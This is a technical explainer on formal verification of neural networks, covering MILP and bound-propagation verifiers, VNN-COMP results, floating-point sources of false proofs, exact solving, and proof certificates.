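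| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 55% (19 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 47% (17 s) | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 58% (20 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 55% (18 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
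| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 51% (16 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | could not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 22% (9 s) | 20% (373 s) | could not run | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | not tested | 0% (2 s) |

Raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds let it settle at most five more images per network. The number of branches it can process grows in proportion to the time, but the number it needs to process can grow exponentially with the number of neurons it has to split.

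Other verifiers that don't use MILP also left many images undecided. With a 2,000-second limit, MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, left 50% undecided on the smallest network and 24% on the convolutional one. nnenum, which computes the set of values each layer can produce, left 44% and 40% undecided. A full MILP encoding did no better. On the smallest network, with up to 10,000 seconds per image, it proved robustness for 40% of the images, while Hybrid MILP proved it for 77%.

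Refined β-CROWN is the most informative comparison because it also uses MILP. It computes very accurate bounds for early neurons with a full encoding, then switches to branch and bound. On the two five-layer networks, its results differ from Hybrid MILP's by at most one image, so most of the improvement over plain α,β-CROWN on these networks comes from tightening bounds with MILP rather than from choosing the neurons carefully. That choice matters more on the deeper and larger networks, where full encodings are too slow.

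Hybrid MILP isn't complete with these settings because it limits the number of open neurons, so a longer time limit alone wouldn't settle the remaining images. Liao and colleagues chose the limits by experiment, which may have favoured these networks, but a gap of 40 images out of 100 is far too large to attribute to tuning alone.

The difference can also be large for a single image. On the network with six layers of 500 neurons, Hybrid MILP proved one image robust up to an ε of about 0.105 (the paper prints 1.054, evidently a misprint), while α,β-CROWN reached only 0.0467 in 10,000 seconds. The smallest ε with a known counterexample was about 0.11, so Hybrid MILP's bound was close to the true limit.

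### Bound propagation with branching

α,β-CROWN answers the same entailment question mostly without a general solver. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range of numbers, whereas α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron by linear functions and substitutes them backwards until only the inputs remain. The one-input network is small enough to follow this by hand.

To find an upper bound on o = h₁ − h₂ − x, we need an upper limit on h₁ and a lower limit on h₂. The top edge of the first triangle gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second neuron, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so h₂ ≥ −αx. Substituting both gives:

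o ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 0.5 + (α − 0.5)x

For x between −1 and 1, the right side is at most 0.5 + |α − 0.5|. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1, and setting it to 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5, the same as the LP relaxation. The verifier improves the slopes by small gradient steps, as in network training. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point.

The bound of 0.5 is still above 0.25, so the verifier splits on the first neuron:

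- If the neuron is on, h₁ = x and o ≤ αx. With α = 0, this gives o ≤ 0.
- If the neuron is off, h₁ = 0 and o ≤ (α − 1)x. With α = 1, this also gives o ≤ 0.

Both bounds are below 0.25, so the claim is proved. These three bound calculations replace the three linear programs in the earlier solution.

The β in the name is for using the condition that defines a branch. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron first and considers the branch where it is off. Then h₂ = 0 and x ≥ 0, and the calculation gives o ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x. Over the full range of x this can reach 1, at x = −1, which isn't in the branch. Since x ≥ 0 here, adding βx with β ≥ 0 can only raise the right side, so this is also valid:

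o ≤ 0.5 + (β − 0.5)x

With β = 0.5, the bound falls from 1 to 0.5. Restricting x to between 0 and 1 would do the same in this example. In a deeper network, though, a split restricts a sum inside the network, which a separate range for each input usually can't express.

For a robustness query, the verifier computes a lower bound on oᵢ − oⱼ for each rival class j and closes a branch once all these bounds are positive. If every branch closes, the query is infeasible, so the claim is entailed. Once a branch fixes every unstable neuron, only a linear program remains, and the best multipliers give its exact optimum. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

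This calculation is fast because substituting backwards through a layer is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many branches at once. α,β-CROWN is also available outside research code, for example through a MathWorks robustness function for MATLAB.

### Where α,β-CROWN still uses MILP

On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can compute tight bounds by its own method and then give the whole query to a MILP solver. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists this among the tool's techniques and notes that some benchmarks require a Gurobi licence. The approach is close to that of Tjeng and colleagues (2017), but its bounds are better and faster to compute. Refined β-CROWN, described above, uses MILP only to tighten bounds before branching.

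MILP solvers can also supply cutting planes. The extension GCP-CROWN takes cuts from CPLEX and adds them to bound propagation. A cut holds for every actual run of the network, so the verifier can multiply it by a non-negative number and add it to the bound, as it does with the condition x ≥ 0. The cuts are valid even if the MILP solver never finishes the query.

GCP-CROWN improved only slightly on β-CROWN for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network. In published figures that Liao and colleagues reproduce, β-CROWN proved 46.5% of images robust in an average of 32 seconds, and GCP-CROWN proved 48.5% in 58 seconds. At most 65% could have been robust. Hybrid MILP gained nine points over α,β-CROWN on the same network, though on the slightly harder set of images used in the table above. This suggests that tighter bounds help more than these cuts.

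### Tighter constraints for neurons with many inputs

Some useful cuts come from a single neuron. The big-M constraints depend on the neuron's sum but not on how the individual inputs produce it. Anderson and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows y = 0.25 with a = 0.5.

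The error can grow with the number of inputs. In another of their examples, a neuron adds up an even number of inputs, each between −γ and γ. If half the inputs are at γ and half at −γ, the sum and the output are both 0. The relaxation allows an output of γ/2 times the number of inputs, which is 39.2 for 784 inputs and γ = 0.1. The tightest possible linear relaxation of this neuron allows only 0 there.

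Anderson and colleagues close this gap with an inequality for every subset I of the inputs. Suppose input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, all the weights wᵢ are positive, and the bias is b. (For a negative weight, swap Lᵢ and Uᵢ.) The inequality is:

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) over i in I, plus a(b + Σ wᵢUᵢ over i not in I)

When a = 1, the right side is the neuron's sum with every input outside I raised to its maximum, so it is at least y. When a = 0, the right side is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) over the inputs in I. None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least 0, which is the value of y. The inequality therefore never excludes an output the neuron can produce.

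If I is empty, this is the big-M constraint y ≤ u·a, and if I contains every input, it is the other big-M upper limit. The remaining subsets give new constraints. In the two-input example, I = {2} gives y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a. Adding this to y ≤ 0.5a gives 2y ≤ x₂, so y must be 0 when x₂ = 0, which rules out the false value of 0.25.

A neuron with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of inputs, so the solver can't list all the inequalities in advance. It first solves the relaxation without them and then looks for one that the solution violates. For each input, it compares wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) with a·wᵢUᵢ, and puts the input in I if the first is smaller. This gives the smallest possible right side after one comparison per input. If y exceeds it, the solver adds that inequality and solves again. Otherwise, the solution satisfies all the inequalities.

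On MNIST verification problems, a few rounds of this reduced Gurobi's solving time by orders of magnitude. The inequalities make the relaxation exact for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently, but not for a whole network. For example, they wouldn't help with the one-input network, because the looseness of its relaxation comes from combining the neurons.

### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in both years. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported the team's fourth consecutive win in 2024, so the 2026 win was its sixth. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third out of seven ranked tools.

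The 2026 regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum score is 2,400. The table lists six of the 13 tools and the main methods their developers describe.

| Place | Tool | Score | Claims proved | Counterexamples | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Bound propagation with branching; MILP on smaller networks |
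| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Bound propagation, branching, MILP and others |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Sets of reachable values, with branching |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | SMT-style search; Gurobi for linear programs |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | Bound propagation with branching; can pass branches to MILP |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | An attack, then bound propagation without branching |

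α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries. Vibecheck came close behind and had no results marked incorrect. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Ladner and colleagues conclude that GPU bound propagation with branch and bound performs best, as it did the year before. None of the leading tools relies on a full MILP encoding alone. The top two both include MILP, but the published results don't identify which queries it settled, so its contribution is unknown.

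NeuralSAT is the clearest test of the SMT approach. It proved more claims than PyRAT but finished behind it, at least partly because 94 of its answers were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition reports list the same version of its code for 2025 and 2026. If that is accurate, different benchmarks and stronger competitors explain its fall from second to fourth. Marabou, an SMT-based successor to Reluplex, came third in 2024 but wasn't ranked in 2025 or 2026.

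Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a baseline entered by one of the organisers, gives a rough idea of what branching adds. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks, but the result still fits the earlier point that good branching helps mostly with proofs.

VNN-COMP may understate the value of MILP on hard queries. Liao and colleagues argue that most past benchmarks in the competition could be solved in tens of seconds, so developers optimised their tools for such cases. Hybrid MILP wasn't among the 2025 or 2026 entries, so there is no direct comparison on the competition's benchmarks.

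### Networks and layers within reach

The 2026 benchmarks range from synthetic test networks with about 100 parameters to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. Some VGG16 queries change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. One image-generation benchmark includes networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The track had only 18 VGG16 queries, so a tool could settle 94% of it without solving any of them.

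The Relusplitter benchmark shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on unstable neurons. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the network still computes the same function. This makes a claim about the network harder to verify without changing whether it is true.

Verifiers can now prove robustness on small colour images for convolutional networks that are much more accurate than the residual network from 2017. That network classified 27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and about 22% robustly at ε = 8/255. A seven-layer convolutional network in Ladner and colleagues' report classifies 57.19% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% both correct and robust at the same ε. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 1.34%. Much of the improvement comes from better training, since a verifier can only prove robustness that the network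 has.

Timeouts are a bigger problem for some of the more accurate networks. At ε = 2/255, a wider version of this network classifies 85.37% of images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% robust and timed out on 14.33%, so the share that is robust could be from about 60% to 75%. Across six such networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out.

α,β-CROWN supports a wider range of layers than MILP alone can encode exactly. It handles convolutional, pooling, residual and recurrent layers, as well as smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which it encloses between lines. It also supports transformers, whose attention layers apply softmax and multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing every ReLU as on or off doesn't make the remaining problem linear. The verifier has to branch on these other functions too, and its completeness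 guarantee for ReLU networks doesn't apply to networks that contain them.

The vision transformers in the competition are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. The models' developers replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The models classify about 60% of images correctly, and the queries use ε = 1/255, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel.

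In the language benchmark, safeNLP, the verifier checks a classifier with 128 hidden ReLUs rather than a transformer. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and the classifier takes a 30-dimensional version of that vector as input. A proof covers every point in a box around the vectors for a sentence and some rewordings of it. The proof doesn't apply to a new rewording whose vector falls outside that box.

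## When the answer "infeasible" is wrong

The proofs so far assumed exact arithmetic, but solvers and networks both round numbers, which can make either answer to a query wrong. The user can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it. A wrong "infeasible" is a false proof that the property holds, and it leaves the user with no input to run and usually no reason to look for one.

A false proof can come from a solver error, in which the constraints have a solution but the solver misses it. It can also come from a deployment gap, in which the solver is right about the constraints but the deployed network behaves differently. A more accurate solver does not close this gap, because the constraints describe a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed program uses floating point, a number format with a fixed number of binary digits.

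### Tolerances

Solvers allow small violations, up to limits called tolerances, because rounding errors would otherwise make them reject correct solutions. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 10⁻⁶ for linear constraints and 10⁻⁵ for an integer variable's distance from a whole number. Users can lower both to 10⁻⁹. The tolerances are absolute, so relative to a variable's size, they are far stricter for a variable with values in the millions than for a pixel between 0 and 1.

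The integrality tolerance matters most in big-M constraints. Suppose a neuron has the very loose bounds l = −1,000,000 and u = 1,000,000. When the neuron is off (a = 0), y ≤ u·a should force its output to 0. But the solver treats a = 0.00001 as 0, and the constraint then allows an output of 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. The other upper limit, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), only requires y ≤ x + 999,990. The solver can therefore accept a solution in which a neuron that receives −5 outputs 10.

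Tighter bounds shrink this error in proportion. With u = 1,000 the neuron can output at most 0.01, and with u = 0.5, as in the two-input network, at most 0.000005. Lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ would still allow an output of 0.001 with the loose bounds. According to Gurobi's manual page for this setting, *IntFeasTol*, very tight values can also make the solver much slower.

An indicator constraint avoids the large constant. According to Gurobi, it may give more accurate solutions but often takes longer to solve. The problem can return if the solver converts the indicator into a big-M constraint internally.

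This error loosens the constraints, so on its own it leads to false counterexamples, not false proofs. A verifier can still produce a false proof if it checks a counterexample by running the network, rejects it as false, and then reports the claim as proved. The solver stopped at the first solution it accepted, without searching the rest of the region. The safe response is to tighten the bounds and solve again, or to leave the claim open.

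### How a solver misses a real solution

*GUROBI General Feasibility*, a page in the manual for the AIMMS modelling system, warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the feasibility tolerance is too low. Tightening tolerances to remove false counterexamples can therefore introduce false proofs.

Large numbers have a similar effect even at the default settings. If a variable can reach 10¹⁰, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ requires about 16 correct digits, which is the limit of the 64-bit numbers that solvers use. Any rounding may then make the solver reject a true solution.

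One of Gurobi's examples is a linear program whose optimum is about −4,497.28. A script multiplies the columns by random factors, which only changes the units of the variables and should not affect the optimum. With factors of up to 10⁷, Gurobi still finds the same value, although it warns that the solution violates a constraint by 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stops after 0.01 seconds and reports "infeasible or unbounded". The program is still feasible, so a verifier that counted this status as a proof would be wrong.

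In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) measured how often such errors happen. They ran a plain branch-and-bound version of SCIP on 57 easy problems and 50 numerically difficult ones, and used exact arithmetic to check whether each decision to close a branch was correct. About 0.0002% of the decisions were wrong on the easy problems and 0.005% on the difficult ones.

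A single wrong decision can produce a false proof. One of the difficult problems, AIM-200, has an optimal value of 200, yet SCIP declared it infeasible in both runs. In one run the search tree had 7,414 leaves, and SCIP was wrong about exactly one. If AIM-200 had been a verification query, that leaf would have contained the counterexample.

Hoen and Gleixner also tried lowering the feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. This removed many false solutions but made the search trees larger, which can create more opportunities for error. Their test problems didn't come from neural networks, so the percentages may not apply to network verification. A query with tight bounds should be numerically easier than the problems in their difficult set.

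### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

A claim can be true of a formula but false of the program that computes it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit floating point its output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

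Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to use such differences systematically to refute robustness proofs. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and for each network took 32 images on which MIPVerify had proved it robust. They darkened each image until, according to MIPVerify, the network was only just robust. Then they searched the permitted region for an image that the network classifies differently when it is actually run.

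They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library, for a total of 320 cases, and refuted the proof in 82. Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, had 32 refutations in 64 cases. The other four methods had between 8 and 18 each.

The failure rate of 26% doesn't apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately darkened theirs until the network was only barely robust on them. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to prove claims that were only barely true, which incidentally kept it from producing these false proofs.

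Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting interval contains the real-number result, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that it can miss the result the deployed program computes, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100 and ten copies of 0.4. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets 4 and then 104. It never has to round, so its interval contains only 104. A program that starts from 100 gets 100.4, rounds it back to 100, and does the same nine more times, so its result is 100, which is outside the verifier's interval.

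Even a verifier that used exact fractions would miss this. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds do cover the deployed network if their calculation exactly follows the network's order of operations, precision and rounding. But that order can depend on the hardware, the library and the number of images processed together, and on some systems it varies from run to run. The bounds could instead use the order that gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding that order is NP-hard.

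People can also build networks to mislead verifiers. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, and each missed at least one such network.

### How much the gap matters for ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence about normally trained networks. It covers a faster kind of robustness proof that needs no solver. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the predicted class's lead over a rival class can change as the input moves. If the lead at an image is greater than L × ε, no input within distance ε can overturn it. For example, with a lead of 2 and L = 5, the prediction is safe for every ε below 0.4. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so these values of ε aren't comparable with the per-pixel limits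 used earlier.

Rounding can produce false certificates even though L usually overstates how quickly the lead can change, which leaves some slack. Murray tested an existing certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, using networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 that ran in 32-bit floating point. He found false certificates for all three and stopped after 30 per network. Their values of ε were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but they rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009 with 16-bit arithmetic.

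He then attacked the certified test images at the usual values of ε for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates. An attack can miss counterexamples, so this doesn't prove that every certificate is correct, but it suggests that the deployment gap is a small practical risk for ordinary networks at ordinary distances. The risk is larger for claims that hold by a very small margin, and for the low-precision formats that many accelerators use.

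Murray's new certifier adds a rounding term to the test, so the lead must be greater than L × ε plus a proved limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region. The certifier takes milliseconds per input and processed a test set of 500,000 examples. It lost relatively few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the loss. The theory covers fully connected networks under standard rounding rules. Murray checked its proofs by computer, but the Python program that applies the theory has no computer-checked proof.

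### Safety margins

The easiest remedy is to prove slightly more than the claim requires. A user can verify robustness for ε = 0.1 but claim it only for ε = 0.0999, or change the negated conclusion from oᵢ ≤ oⱼ to oᵢ ≤ oⱼ + 0.001. The second change requires the solver to prove that class i leads by more than 0.001 everywhere in the region.

Adding a margin takes almost no extra computation, but Jia and Rinard stress that it gives no guarantee. A margin works only if it is larger than the total error, which users rarely know. The error also depends on the network's scale. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes a margin of 0.001 a thousand times smaller relative to the scores.

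A proved bound on rounding error, like Murray's, would turn the margin into a guarantee against the deployment gap. If every deployed score stays within d of its real-number value throughout the region, and the solver proves that class i leads every rival by more than 2d there, the deployed network must predict class i. The query is no harder than before, but the user still has to trust the solver's answer.

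Verifying the deployed code directly would remove the need for a margin to cover the deployment gap, but current tools are far from able to do this. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, including complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

### Exact solving

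Since version 10.0, SCIP has had a mode that solves MILPs exactly, with no tolerances, so a value of 0.00001 no longer counts as 0. Calculating everything in fractions would be too slow, so SCIP solves most relaxations in floating point and corrects the results to get bounds that are guaranteed to be valid. It calls an exact linear programming solver only at selected points or when the correction fails.

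Hojny and colleagues compared this exact mode with ordinary SCIP on a standard set of MILP problems, with three runs per problem and two hours per run. The exact mode solved 161 runs and the ordinary mode 342. They estimate that exact solving is currently about ten times slower than the default, and three to four times slower than ordinary SCIP restricted to the same features. The exact mode has only one branching rule and one family of cutting planes, so the gap may narrow as more are added. The slowdown also varies greatly between problems, so it could be much smaller or larger for a neural network query.

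An exact solver needs bounds l and u that are valid in exact arithmetic, and the script has to pass on the weights without rounding them. A script that writes the weights to six decimal places gives the solver a slightly different network. The weights can be passed on exactly because every floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2.

Exact solving also does not close the deployment gap. A proof about real-number arithmetic would apply directly to a network that computes in exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supported exact fractions.

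### Fixed-point networks

A fixed-point network closes the deployment gap by using arithmetic that a MILP can describe exactly. Each number is a multiple of some fixed step. If the weights and neuron outputs are multiples of 1/16 and the biases are multiples of 1/256, then every product of a weight and an output is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every neuron's sum. Integer hardware can add these numbers in any order and get the same result, provided no sum overflows.

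Floating-point hardware can also work. Jia and Rinard point out that if its error is always less than half a step (here 1/512), rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes the error.

Before the next layer, the network must round each output back to a multiple of 1/16. Rounding a value v down to k/16 means choosing the whole number k for which k ≤ 16v < k + 1. A MILP can't express the strict inequality, but because 16v is itself a multiple of 1/16, the inequality is equivalent to 16v ≤ k + 15/16. The strict comparison in a negated conclusion can be replaced in the same way. If t is a multiple of 1/256, o₁ > t is equivalent to o₁ ≥ t + 1/256.

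This encoding needs an integer variable for every neuron that rounds, even if the neuron is always on and would need no binary variable in an ordinary ReLU network. Coarse steps can also reduce accuracy. Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights and activations limited to two values. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks, which use these coarse number formats, than for ordinary ones.

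Solver errors are still possible with fixed-point networks, although steps of 1/256 are much larger than the usual tolerances.

### A certificate for the one-input network

A certificate lets a user rely on a fast solver without trusting it. The certificate lists the reasons why a query is infeasible, and a small separate program checks them using exact fractions.

Farkas' lemma states that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, then multiplying some of them by non-negative numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0.25 ≤ 0. The multipliers form a Farkas certificate.

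The one-input network needs one for each branch of its three-node search tree. Its output is h₁ − h₂ − x, and the negated conclusion is 0.25 ≤ h₁ − h₂ − x. In the branch a₁ = 0, the constraints include h₁ ≤ 0 and −h₂ − x ≤ 0. Adding all three gives:

h₁ − h₂ − x + 0.25 ≤ h₁ − h₂ − x

The variables cancel and leave 0.25 ≤ 0. In the branch a₁ = 1, the constraints include h₁ ≤ x and −h₂ ≤ 0. Adding these to the negated conclusion again gives 0.25 ≤ 0. All the multipliers are 1.

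A complete certificate must also show that the two branches cover every case. VIPR, a certificate format for MILP, has four kinds of step, which Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, lists. A step can add multiples of constraints, round an inequality between whole numbers, assume a branching condition, or combine two branches. The one-input proof needs five steps and no rounding:

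| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ ≤ 0 | Assumption |
| 2 | 0.25 ≤ 0 | Add step 1, h₁ ≤ a₁, −h₂ − x ≤ 0 and the negated conclusion |
| 3 | a₁ ≥ 1 | Assumption |
| 4 | 0.25 ≤ 0 | Add step 3, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁, −h₂ ≤ 0 and the negated conclusion |
| 5 | 0.25 ≤ 0, with no assumptions | a₁ is a whole number, so step 1 or step 3 must hold |

A floating-point solver can supply the multipliers even though it rounds them. If it returns 0.9999999 instead of 1 as the multiplier for h₁ ≤ 0 in the first branch, the sum is 0.25 ≤ 0.0000001 × h₁. This is still a contradiction because h₁ is at most 1.

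The correction needs finite bounds on the variables, and a robustness query always has them. In Hoen and Gleixner's tests, fast checks of this kind confirmed 94% of SCIP's decisions on the easy problems, but only 65% on those with unbounded variables.

The certificate also shows which constraints the proof used, so it can expose a vacuous entailment, as an irreducible infeasible subsystem can. It can also help a solver recover from a bad branching choice. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a verifier can reuse certificates for this purpose by recording which branching conditions each one depends on.

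A valid certificate doesn't show that the constraints describe the network correctly. If a mistyped bound excluded the only counterexample, the query would still have a valid certificate of infeasibility. A verifier can guard against this by also certifying its bounds, with multipliers that derive each bound from earlier constraints.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has an example with two neuron outputs, z₁ and z₂, and a margin of 1/2 − z₁ − z₂ that must not be negative. The paper first certifies that both outputs are at most 1/4. It then rules out margins of −1/12 or lower, because these would require z₁ + z₂ to be at least 7/12. This step does not cover violations smaller than 1/12, but the two bounds rule them out by limiting the sum to 1/2.

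### Certificates from MILP solvers

SCIP's exact mode can write a VIPR certificate while it solves. According to Hojny and colleagues, writing and checking the certificate take no longer than solving. One of the available checkers has a formal proof of correctness.

The certificate usually covers only the problem that remains after presolve, because VIPR can't express the presolve steps. According to SCIP's documentation, certificates are also incomplete while cutting planes are on, which is the default. A user who wants a complete proof about the original constraints directly from SCIP therefore has to turn off presolve and cutting planes, both of which can reduce branching.

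Szeider's tool, Vorc, builds certificates from outside the solver. It runs its own branch and bound, uses Gurobi to solve each relaxation, and converts the multipliers into fractions that it checks exactly. On 69 generated problems that both tools solved, Vorc's certificates were on average 14 times smaller than SCIP's. On 223 standard problems, with a one-hour limit per problem, Vorc certified 21 and SCIP certified 33, but only seven problems were certified by both.

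For ex9, one of the seven problems, SCIP's certificate was 687 bytes long, while Vorc's was 5 MB. The most likely explanation is that presolve had already done nearly all the solving, so SCIP's certificate proves very little about the original problem.

Only one of Vorc's 21 certificates proves infeasibility. Szeider notes that several of the problems Vorc failed on are infeasible but have feasible relaxations. A true claim about a network produces this kind of query whenever the solver has to branch, so the method may need cutting planes and presolve before it is useful for verification.

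### Certificates from network verifiers

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can write a proof tree with a Farkas certificate at every leaf. It also records a certificate for each bound it derives during the search, and the proofs become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) shrinks them by working backwards from each contradiction and deleting the bounds it didn't use. It also deletes bounds that a contradiction used but doesn't need. If a sum gives 0.25 ≤ 0, for example, the proof can drop a bound that contributes only 0.1, because 0.15 ≤ 0 is still a contradiction.

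The table shows averages for four of their six benchmarks, with the original value first and the value after this reduction second.

| Benchmark | Certificates per proof | Seconds to verify | Seconds to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 250 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |
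| Small network with other activations | 55,343 → 34,853 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |

On the MNIST network, checking an original proof took longer than finding it. Memory was the bigger problem for collision avoidance, where the original version ran out of its 16 GB on 57 of 180 queries. Deleting only the unused bounds eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved claims from 82 to 107, although 29 queries still timed out.

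In some runs, Marabou also failed to certify its own answer to one collision avoidance query, and Isac and colleagues suspect that numerical instability was the cause. Without a proof check, the user would have had no warning.

The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could repeat the kind of error it is supposed to catch. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first formally verified checker for neural network proofs.

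Isac and colleagues count only a handful of attempts to make network verifiers produce proofs. Their largest network has 1,750 ReLUs, far fewer than in the largest networks α,β-CROWN can handle.
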